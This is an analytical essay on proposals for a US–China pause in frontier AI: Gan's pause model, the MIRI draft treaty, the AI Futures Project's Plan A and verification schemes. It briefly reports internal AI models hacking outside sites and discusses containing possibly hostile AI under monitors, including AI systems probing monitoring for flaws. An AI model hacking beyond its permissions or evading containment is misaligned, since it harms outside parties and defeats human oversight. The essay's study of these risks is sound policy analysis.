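In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model of a leader and a follower to ask how long a pause between them could last. Gan measures capability from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

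The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as it gets more compute and better models, and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month (about 10.6 percent in the main example). In the simplest version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*. If the gap is *G* and diffusion closes a share *δ* of it per month, the follower's total speed is *a* + *δG*. If the leader stops with the gap at *G*, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

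Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader, advancing at the same speed, and gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion. When the leader halts, the follower at first continues at its old speed. It slows as the gap closes because it has less left to learn from the leader, and by the end it is moving at a fifth of its old speed. It needs about 12 months to catch up, compared with six for a follower that relied entirely on its own research.

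Gan's model takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs, both from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan calculated that they implied diffusion equal to 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

On these figures, a leader could pause alone for up to a year before losing its lead. The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 were unilateral and much shorter. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training new models after disclosing in July that internal models had hacked outside sites, and that they largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. AsiaOne reports that around the start of December, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Each company chose its own conditions for restarting, and its rivals had promised nothing in return.

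A reciprocal pause keeps the gap between the leader and the follower the same. Its immediate effect on safety may be similar to that of the leader pausing alone. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause with continued safety research cuts the probability of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone, and to 27 percent if both pause. But a leader that paused alone would have used up its lead by the end of the year, while two countries that paused together could extend the pause for a second year.

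### Why the warning time shrinks

During Gan's reciprocal pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement after a year can therefore do its own research twice as fast as it could have on the first day. It would need 8.6 months to reach the halted leader instead of 12. If it broke the agreement after two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

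Inspectors who compared the two countries' models would see the same gap throughout the freeze, even if one country kept adding computing capacity. Similarly, Iran could have stopped enriching uranium in 2014 but kept installing centrifuges.

The leader's concern is the *response window*, the time it has to discover a secret program early enough to restart its own before the follower overtakes it. This window is the catch-up time minus the time the restart takes.

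Gan's equations imply that a freeze on chips would stop the window from shrinking, though Gan does not model such a freeze. If compute did not grow during the pause, a breakout in the second year would take as long as one at the start. This is a strong argument for including chip production in any long pause, especially because new chips are among the easiest parts of frontier AI to count.

### What monitoring is worth

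Gan then asks whether two governments would agree to a pause and keep to it. In the main example, each government gets 3.2 (in arbitrary units) if it advances secretly and the rival does not respond, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Deng and Conitzer's game.

If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both return to a race worth 1.0. If the probability of discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. This equals 2.5, the value of honest cooperation, when *p* is about 32 percent.

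Monitoring has to achieve this within the response window, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Neither government will accept monitoring that costs it more than 1.5, which is its gain from a joint pause over a race. With a 12-month window, enough monitoring costs each side 0.86. The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. By month 24 it would be 1.8, and both governments would refuse.

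| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal compute | Never holds |
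| The two are equal in capability and compute, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both governments will pay more for monitoring.

The agreement does not break down at month 31.8 because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months. With about four months left, a cheat no longer has time to overtake the leader before it restarts on schedule. But the main example's 18.9 months is far short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a published proposal that Gan set out to test.

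A follower with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten the window needed to 3.45 months, and an agreement between such close rivals could at least begin.

### The assumptions behind the dates

The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. These assume milder risks than the scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. When Gan used the scenario's risks, restarting the race was so dangerous that the leader at first preferred to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually made the threat to restart believable, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

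Lowering the risk from a race did not help either. In a version with a 28 percent risk, the threat was believable from the start, but avoiding a race was worth so much less that the agreement lasted only 0.1 months at the same monitoring cost.

Deterring cheating also requires only a low chance of detection. At 32 percent, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Security officials would probably want that figure to be much lower. Under Gan's formula, cutting it to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each side about 5.2, more than three times what it is willing to pay.

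Another assumption is that overtaking the halted leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful before then. The safety benefits also depend on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. A two-year joint pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7 percent if it can, but only to 79 percent if the slower country's program remains dangerous.

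Gan acknowledges that the model fixes the follower's path in advance and assumes that the governments do not renegotiate and that compute grows at the same rate whatever they agree. The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, while false alarms and private intelligence could make it harder. The model's monitoring cost also leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn, which was Khrushchev's main objection in 1961. The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any of the dates, because it requires only that compute keeps growing while capability stays fixed.

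### How far ahead the United States is

The United States led China in AI by a few months, according to experts quoted in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), although President Trump said in January 2026 that it led "by a lot". Epoch AI put the average gap at seven months, with a range of four to 14, using models released up to December 2025. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that China's best models trailed by "several months or more". Stanford's AI Index found a much narrower gap in performance, although a small difference in scores can still take months to close. The best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, MeriTalk reports.

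Raschka's comparison in December put the best Chinese open model 93 days behind the best public closed one. All these estimates are based mainly on released models, so the gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

Gan's six months is therefore plausible but may be too high. If the lag is three months and diffusion still provides four-fifths of China's progress, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of about six months, which is less than the 6.9 months the main example requires.

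A larger doubt is that China seems to have much more compute, relative to the United States, than the follower in Gan's main example. That follower does its own research as if it had just 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. By the AI Futures Project's figures, DeepSeek has very roughly 10 to 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, and if the United States has five times as much compute as China, China as a whole has 20 percent of the American total. In one of Gan's variations, the follower's own research runs at 0.42 of the leader's speed, which corresponds to about 18 percent of the leader's compute. That follower catches up in 7.6 months, and the agreement can hold only until month 2.5. Unless monitoring is considerably cheaper than Gan assumed, a pause between the United States and China that let both keep adding chips would probably be fragile within months.

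### What the two governments want

The American government has shown little interest in a freeze. When reporters asked Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). In December, The News International reported that he had rejected calls for a pause because restrictions would help China.

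Beijing's first response was also hostile. Asked in September about the calls for a slowdown, a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said at a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount". A few days later, when journalists asked about Amodei's global pause, the foreign ministry was milder. Its spokeswoman called for a governance framework "based on broad consensus" and for measures to keep AI under control, but neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

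China might lose less from a freeze than these statements suggest. Chan argues that its policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government than about building the most capable model, and a freeze on capability would still let them use AI in those ways. But they would have to accept second place for as long as the freeze lasted, and American export controls would make that harder to justify at home.

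Amodei considers a looser slowdown more realistic than a pause. Under this approach, democracies would constrain China with export controls and better security, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) provides some evidence for that motive, reporting that in September China's minister of state security listed a threat to the political regime among six main risks from AI. Such restraint would not depend on American promises, but Washington would have no agreed way to check it.

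## Two published plans for staged AI restraint

Two research groups have published plans for how the United States and China could pause AI development. In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty that would stop large training runs soon after it took effect. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes "Plan A", in which the two governments let AI keep improving under joint control and pause it later. Both groups want to delay *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. MIRI would wait decades if necessary, while Plan A would delay it from 2030 to 2040.

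### The MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues would set two limits on training compute. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only training methods on an approved list. Training below 10^22 would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models, because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025 and the public can download many of those.

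The upper limit is lower than what developers already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft cites START I and the Washington naval treaty of 1922 as precedents for setting a limit below present levels, but those treaties made states scrap warheads and ships. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which the draft also cites, is a closer match because it capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and left existing warheads alone, much as the draft would let people keep using existing models.

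Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in declared and monitored facilities. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners could still use their chips for permitted work. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could pass the lower limit but would take impractically long to pass the upper one.

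Each government would also submit a register of its chips within the 120 days, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. This rule would stop governments from taking chips out of the count by labelling them as broken, much as states did with tanks under the CFE Treaty by labelling them as awaiting export.

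Scher and colleagues considered moving the chips in tiers, with 10 days for data centers holding more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those holding more than 10,000. This would let inspectors find the biggest sites first, but it would also give states longer to hide the smaller ones.

### Six stages without dates

Appendix C of the draft describes how the two countries might reach the treaty. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The path has no dates and no formal conditions for moving between stages, so the last column of the table is inferred from the order of the measures.

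| Stage | What the United States and China each give | What other states do | What the next stage seems to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joint declaration; a promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections; limited data on chips and research | Join early talks and help to fund safety research | Basic tracking of chips and some research on verification |
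| 2 | Yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and their data centers; advance notice of large training runs | Report data centers and large models voluntarily | Data that both sides believe |
| 3 | Negotiations on the limits; trials of ways to check how chips are used | Make safety commitments and pay for shared research facilities | A signed treaty and methods that passed the trials |
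| 4 | The whole treaty: training limits, monitored chips and a ban on some research | Join the treaty | Time without a breakout |
| 5 | Work on making superintelligence safe and on its social effects | Share the work | Solutions to those problems |
| 6 | Superintelligence, built with the solutions from stage 5 | Keep up the safety arrangements | Not applicable |

In principle, this avoids a sequencing dispute because the two countries do the same things at the same time. But the first three stages don't limit anyone's AI development, and nearly all the restraint comes in stage 4, so the staged bargain has one very large step after several small ones. A government could go through the first three stages, learn where its rival's data centers are, and then decline to sign. Khrushchev had a similar fear about inspectors in 1961. The stage 2 reports would, however, leave out model weights and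 algorithms.

Equal obligations would also burden the two countries unequally. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but accept this because they think superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it. The immediate loss might be smaller than that sounds, because American companies could keep running their existing models, and Chinese companies could not legally use as much compute to train new ones to match them. The United States would mainly lose the chance to use its larger stock of chips to get further ahead.

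### Two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could unilaterally change the training limits, but only for thirty days.

The Council would also have to approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether a great power should be able to veto penalties against itself. Under the 2015 Iran deal, a veto could not block penalties, because UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

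If the Council were deadlocked, a government could still act alone. The draft lets any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence use cyberattacks, seizures of chips or military strikes to stop it. Sanctions and other measures should come first unless time is short, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. But a penalty imposed by the Council would presumably need the punished country's consent, which leaves few small penalties between a complaint and an attack, even though Schelling thought small penalties were the credible ones.

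A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The INF Treaty let the United States leave after six months with no such condition. Scher and colleagues say this condition goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government determined to race would probably refuse to give up its chips as well.

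### Plan A's rising ceiling

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains what the two governments would do and in what order:

1. They take joint control of new AI chips. The few companies that design and make the chips sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check the factories.
2. They locate existing chips through sales records and the size and power use of data centers. The project expects them to find 98.5 percent.
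3. They move all these chips to licensed data centers that the other country can audit.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. They then use huge numbers of these AI systems to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

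The first three steps amount to a baseline declaration and a freeze on secrecy. The fourth applies the no-advantage principle to growth instead of cuts. No schedule since 1961 had tried to do this so directly. The closest precedent is SALT II, which set a ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles above the number either side already had.

The AI Futures Project lets the ceiling rise partly because it expects the deal to fail eventually. Its contributor cites the lapsed START treaties and the Iran deal, and thinks governments that did nothing for fifty years would end up back where they started. Another reason is the missing 1.5 percent of chips. The project calculates that a secret program using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. Better chips and algorithms would also shrink the data center a dangerous project needs, until inspectors could no longer find it.

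MIRI shares most of the worries behind Plan A but draws the opposite conclusion about research. Its draft would ban work on more capable general models and on anything that would undermine verification. Under Plan A, companies could keep looking for better algorithms but would have to publish them, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter objected that publication might spread a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. One of the scenario's authors replied that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to tighter rules if governments wanted them. The author was also tentative about the choice of Plan A, and called "Plan S", a stricter option that the project also sketched, a serious proposal that "might even be better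 than Plan A".

### Data centers within the rival's reach

Plan A tries to get most of its progress from more chips rather than better algorithms. One advantage is that governments can destroy chips, but nobody can take back a published method. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop the messages and bomb the data centers. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

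In models where disarmament is irreversible, a cheated state has little left to withhold. Under this plan, it could remove most of what its rival had gained since the deal began. That threat has to apply to a great deal of growth, as these Forethought figures on shares of the world's AI compute show.

| | United States | China | Other countries | United States to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |
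| 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |

Over the same period, total compute would grow about 10,000-fold. If the world started with 100 units, the United States would go from 80 to 350,000 and China from 8 to 200,000. The arms treaties evened out holdings by reducing the larger side's, whereas Plan A would do so by having the smaller side's grow faster. The ratio between the two countries' compute would fall, but the gap would grow from 72 units to 150,000.

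Forethought, which compares all this compute to dry tinder, worries mainly about an *intelligence explosion*, the runaway progress that could begin once AI does AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast. Compute would be up about 100-fold by the start of 2033, so an explosion that would have taken a year before that growth would take about two weeks. By 2040 it would take less than a day. Anyone who cheated could also start with all the banned algorithms, since the companies would have published them.

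Gan's model of a pause, which assumed that compute grows fourfold a year, showed the same danger. In Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year through 2033 and then by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 a year. Warning time would therefore shrink more slowly during the pause than in Gan's model, but by then it would already be very short.

The threat to destroy the data centers may also be hard to believe. Forethought points out that nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. The same fear would discourage a government from attacking a cheat's data centers. An attacking government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides.

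China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country would keep a reserve of chips in storage, out of the rival's reach, in the same proportions as before the deal. If each side destroyed the other's data centers, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Because this would improve the United States' relative position, some Chinese officials might fear that Washington would invent a violation.

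Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centers, without asking a human. That would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm far more dangerous. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a dangerous training run might look like a disagreement among experts, as the critic replied in a discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*

Its other suggestion is to ban new chips and chip factories first and let capability rise slowly through better software. Software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and the resulting models might reason in ways that people cannot read. But governments could add chips later if relying on software went badly, whereas they would struggle to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of data centers. The history of chemical weapons supports this argument, because the United States took until 2023 to destroy weapons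 it had stopped wanting decades earlier.

### Compared with the treaty schedules

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | INF and START I |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit does | Stays below today's largest training runs | Rises, then holds from the mid-2030s | Falls at set dates |
| Unequal holdings | Same training limit for both | China's share of compute grows | Equal ceilings, or zero |
| Dates | 120 days for moving chips; none for the stages | Approximate years | Fixed deadlines |
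| Who opens the next step | Both governments, by consensus | Both governments, by bargaining | Nobody; the calendar does |
| Destruction | As a penalty, or when a country leaves | As a penalty | Required throughout |

Both AI plans phase in controls and ceilings instead of reductions. A state that complies keeps its chips and existing models. The arms treaties required states to destroy equipment, but under these plans that happens mainly when a state fails to comply.

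Letting countries keep their chips makes the plans easier to accept, but a country could still break out at any time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with working chips might build superintelligence before others could stop it, while one that had lost its chips and factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. Their draft does let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production, which on Gan's reasoning would help keep the warning time from shrinking.

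### Who decides what is dangerous

Plan A has detailed rules for revealing what each country does with its chips, but almost none for settling disagreements about it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

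The critic argues that an agreement should replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable, especially if a failed negotiation could end with both economies destroyed. A more predictable procedure may be hard to find, because one that suited one government would tend to put off the other. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought that openness and mutual vulnerability would be a large improvement on the present even without one.

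That may be true, but Plan A's schedule depends on repeated agreement. McCloy and Zorin also left open who would decide when a stage was complete, and their governments never got far enough to find out what would happen. Under Plan A, the question would come up every time someone wanted to raise the ceiling or use a new algorithm.

The two plans also differ in what happens if governments deadlock over a new training method. The MIRI draft prohibits the method in monitored runs until it is on the approved list, and either government can keep it off, so a deadlock would block it. In the 2031 episode, the Chinese method apparently stays legal until China agrees to ban it, so a deadlock would leave the developer free to use it.

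### Whether either government would sign

Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. He argues that Washington would probably reject those concessions, but that Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Forethought adds that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centers, China would be in a much stronger position to win the resulting race. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

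China might also not think it needs the deal. In the scenario, it signs because it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants and industrial robots. A rising power might not conclude that only a very intrusive agreement could save it. The author replied that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would be more likely to want one if China were stronger.

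This is a reasonable answer, but it makes agreement depend on timing. Whichever country is ahead at the time has less reason to sign. A country that is behind may also refuse if it expects to catch up, as the Soviet Union did in 1964 when it trailed in missiles and rejected Johnson's proposed freeze. China could make the same calculation.

Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, called Plan A naive about politics and asked what would happen to Taiwan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, answers this point by repeating the claim that the present course is terrible for China and that China's leaders will come to see this, but the answer does not mention Taiwan. Krier also objected to central planning, and the project replied that companies would stay private and that publishing the evidence would let anyone check the regulators' work.

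Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. In MIRI's plan, Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will to adopt their agreement does not exist, and that they wrote it so that governments would have something ready if this changed. Its six stages are meant to let less demanding measures start sooner.

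### Other countries

Both plans would soon have to include other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that the next-closest developer would undermine a deal between the United States and China alone in perhaps a couple of years. They would offer other countries security and access to AI, refuse most chip sales to those that stay out, and use sanctions or force as a last resort. The United States and China would still decide who could join the Council.

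Plan A would offer members access to AI systems, a share of the wealth, and data centers on their own territory. Rodriguez and Cox describe an agreement that would eventually include every country with a major AI program or an important part of the chip supply chain, with each country regulating its own companies. But Astral Codex Ten expects these countries to have little real vote because it thinks they could not do much with AI on their own. That is hard to reconcile with the project's own figures, in which they would together have 45 percent of the world's compute by 2040, more than either the United States or China.

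They would also complicate the threat of destruction. Forethought imagines that Europe catches up and has to put some data centers where the United States could destroy them and others where China could. The United States could then no longer stop a European violation without China's help, and China and Europe together could start a race that the United States could not prevent. The CFE Treaty had a similar weakness, because it balanced two alliances and lost that balance when the members of one joined the other.

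### Unfinished verification

Both schedules depend on technology that is not ready. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for monitoring Plan A's data centers would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would cost several billion dollars at first, and later 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data center. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips that could enforce limits by themselves would take two to five years, and would put inspectors in the data centers until then.

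Forethought doubts that either side could detect cheating reliably within days, particularly if millions of expert-level AI systems were looking for flaws in the monitoring. MIRI's draft could rely on slower detection at first because it would stop training before such systems exist. MIRI thinks the draft would work if governments adopted it today but might not if they waited.

Monitoring would also affect ordinary users. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A would let governments read most of what people ask AI to do, since only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would run under a full guarantee that companies keep no records. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing were private. MIRI's authors admit that their measures could help authoritarian governments but think that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power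 more.

### When the limits would end

The arms treaties were meant to keep their limits in place, but the limits in both AI plans are meant to end, so those plans need conditions for relaxing them.

Scher and colleagues suggest that AI safety researchers should first have years of success solving problems of this kind and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should also have strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to do the work. They might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions have no set dates, and because the Council acts by consensus, either government could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

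Plan A's ceiling depends on containment. The AI systems of the mid-2030s would run inside guarded data centers, watched by people and other AI systems, with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. The project thinks this could contain systems at the level of the best human experts even if some were hostile, but not superintelligence. Governments would therefore go no further until they were very confident that the systems shared human aims. In the scenario, this happens around 2040, and governments then give AI the final say over dangerous decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, partly so that nobody can break the deal. Astral Codex Ten treats the date as part of the story and thinks the world should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it after this handover.

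Before the handover, though, Plan A assumes the deal will not last, which would push governments to relax the limits before they are sure. Scher and colleagues foresee the same pressure, writing that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Two governments could also disagree about whether the same research was good enough. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors from both sides could watch a missile burn and sign a record of its destruction. Nobody has yet devised an equivalent test for whether superintelligence would be safe. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open to debate, and Plan A would leave the disagreement to bargaining.

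## Exchanging openness for restraint between the United States and China

Both plans would let the United States and China check each other's data centers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this kind of access has been the main obstacle to arms control. A government can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect, so fear of cheating alone does not explain why agreements are so rare. But inspectors also learn things that could help their own side in a war or an arms race.

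### Transparency and security

An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement.

Suppose a government could start a secret weapons program that costs 2, in arbitrary units, and has a 20 percent chance of succeeding before the next check. Success would be worth 40, so cheating would gain 6 on average (0.2 × 40 − 2). If the agreement is worth 10 to this government, the risk of losing it has to be at least 60 percent to deter cheating. The government loses the agreement if the program succeeds or if inspectors discover it first. Success ends the agreement because the new weapons soon become obvious. With a chance *p* of discovery, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.8*p*, which reaches 60 percent when *p* is 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but the rule comes from Coe and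 Vaynman's model, without its discount for delay.

If success were worth only 30, a 25 percent chance of discovery would be enough. Similarly, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a complete ban because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less.

Security concerns limit how much openness a state can accept. If inspections thorough enough to catch half of all cheating would also show a rival how to win a war, no level of inspection suits both sides. The paper's online appendix shows that the main results hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

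Iraq is the clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces and away from the security office that had hidden the programs and also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusal as evidence that he still had banned weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

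In the INF negotiations of the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty instead limited access and relied on a sensor at the Soviet missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

The theory is less convincing as an explanation of timing. Coe and Vaynman say that satellites had made inspectors unnecessary by the time of SALT I, which is why it succeeded and the freeze proposed in 1964 failed. But by 1972 the Soviet Union had also overtaken the United States in launchers, so a freeze would no longer leave it with fewer. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible. That would fit Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985.

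### What each AI disclosure reveals

Openness about AI can give the other side the capability itself, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model. An inspector who learned how an SS-20 missile worked still needed a factory to build one.

Other features of AI make the problem worse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous when the item being limited is small, resembles civilian products and sits next to other secrets. Model weights are easy to carry, and AI chips also do civilian work. Companies own most American data centers, so inspecting them should be less sensitive than inspecting military bases, but the machines inside hold trade secrets and customers' data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

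The table arranges measures from that study and from Baker and colleagues by how much each measure reveals. Neither study ranks them this way, and the order of neighboring rows is debatable.

| Measure | What the rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and other outside observation | Large sites and their power supply | In use |
| National chip totals | Quantities only | Could start now, but hard to check |
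| Lists of data centers, with visits to count chips | Locations, sizes and layouts | Mostly ordinary inspection work |
| Power meters and similar sensors | How heavily each site is working | Sensors and analysis need development |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower programs | Possibly plans and methods | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Only a result, if the computer doing the check is secure; otherwise code, data and weights | Needs secure shared computers and better tests |
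| Devices that read data passing between chips | Only a result, if the device is secure; otherwise methods and weights | Needs new equipment |
| Recording features built into the chips | The most detailed account of what each chip did | Serious security problems; some chips may need replacing |

Even a national total can be sensitive. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". China might be similarly reluctant to disclose how many chips it has. An honest total would show how short of them it was, and a total above its known legal purchases would also suggest smuggling.

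Under the last three measures, a device checks secret material, and the rival is meant to learn only whether the work broke the rules. Harack and colleagues describe a data center that both countries have examined and that runs such checks in private. It would serve the same purpose for AI as the INF sensor did for missiles, but because the device must handle the secrets itself, both sides would need to trust its hardware and software completely.

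Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including training spread across many small sites and rapid progress in algorithms. Baker and colleagues add that a government could prove it had obeyed a technical rule, such as a limit on operations, without proving that its model was safe.

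### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is only an illustration, which neither the two studies nor the two governments have proposed. It takes its disclosures from the studies and pairs each with a restraint. Both countries would begin each step on the same day.

| Step | Each side discloses | Each side accepts | Lost for good if the other side stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 90 days | Its total number of AI chips | No new AI chips in service; new deliveries stay in sealed storage | Secrecy about the total, and up to 90 days' use of the new chips |
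| 2. One year | A list of large data centers, with inspections of a random sample each quarter | No training run larger than the largest that either side has declared | Secrecy about the sites, time not spent on larger runs, and any lead that the follower has closed |
| 3. After joint trials of the equipment | Continuous monitoring of all large data centers | A training limit one-tenth as high | Secrecy about how it uses its chips, more training time and, if a device leaks, methods or weights |

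In the deals with Iran and North Korea, the parties argued over whose turn it was to act. In this exchange, each side must do the same thing on the same date, so that dispute should be less likely.

The first step, a 90-day halt on installing new chips, carries little military risk. AI computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the halt would delay additions equal to about 25 percent of the existing stock. A side that secretly kept installing chips would gain roughly that much, and its rival could catch up by installing the chips it had stored. The halt would do almost nothing for safety, because existing chips could still train new models. Its purpose would be to give each government a total to compare with the records of the few companies that make the chips.

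With the sampling in the second step, a higher chance of detecting a violation means exposing more sites. Suppose a country lists 50 sites and inspectors choose five at random every quarter. Over a year, any one site has a 34 percent chance of at least one visit. If inspectors always recognize a violation, that is also their chance of catching one that continues all year at a single site. It is just above the 32 percent at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in Gan's main example. But on average, inspectors would also have seen inside 34 percent of the sites. With ten visits a quarter, both figures would rise to 59 percent.

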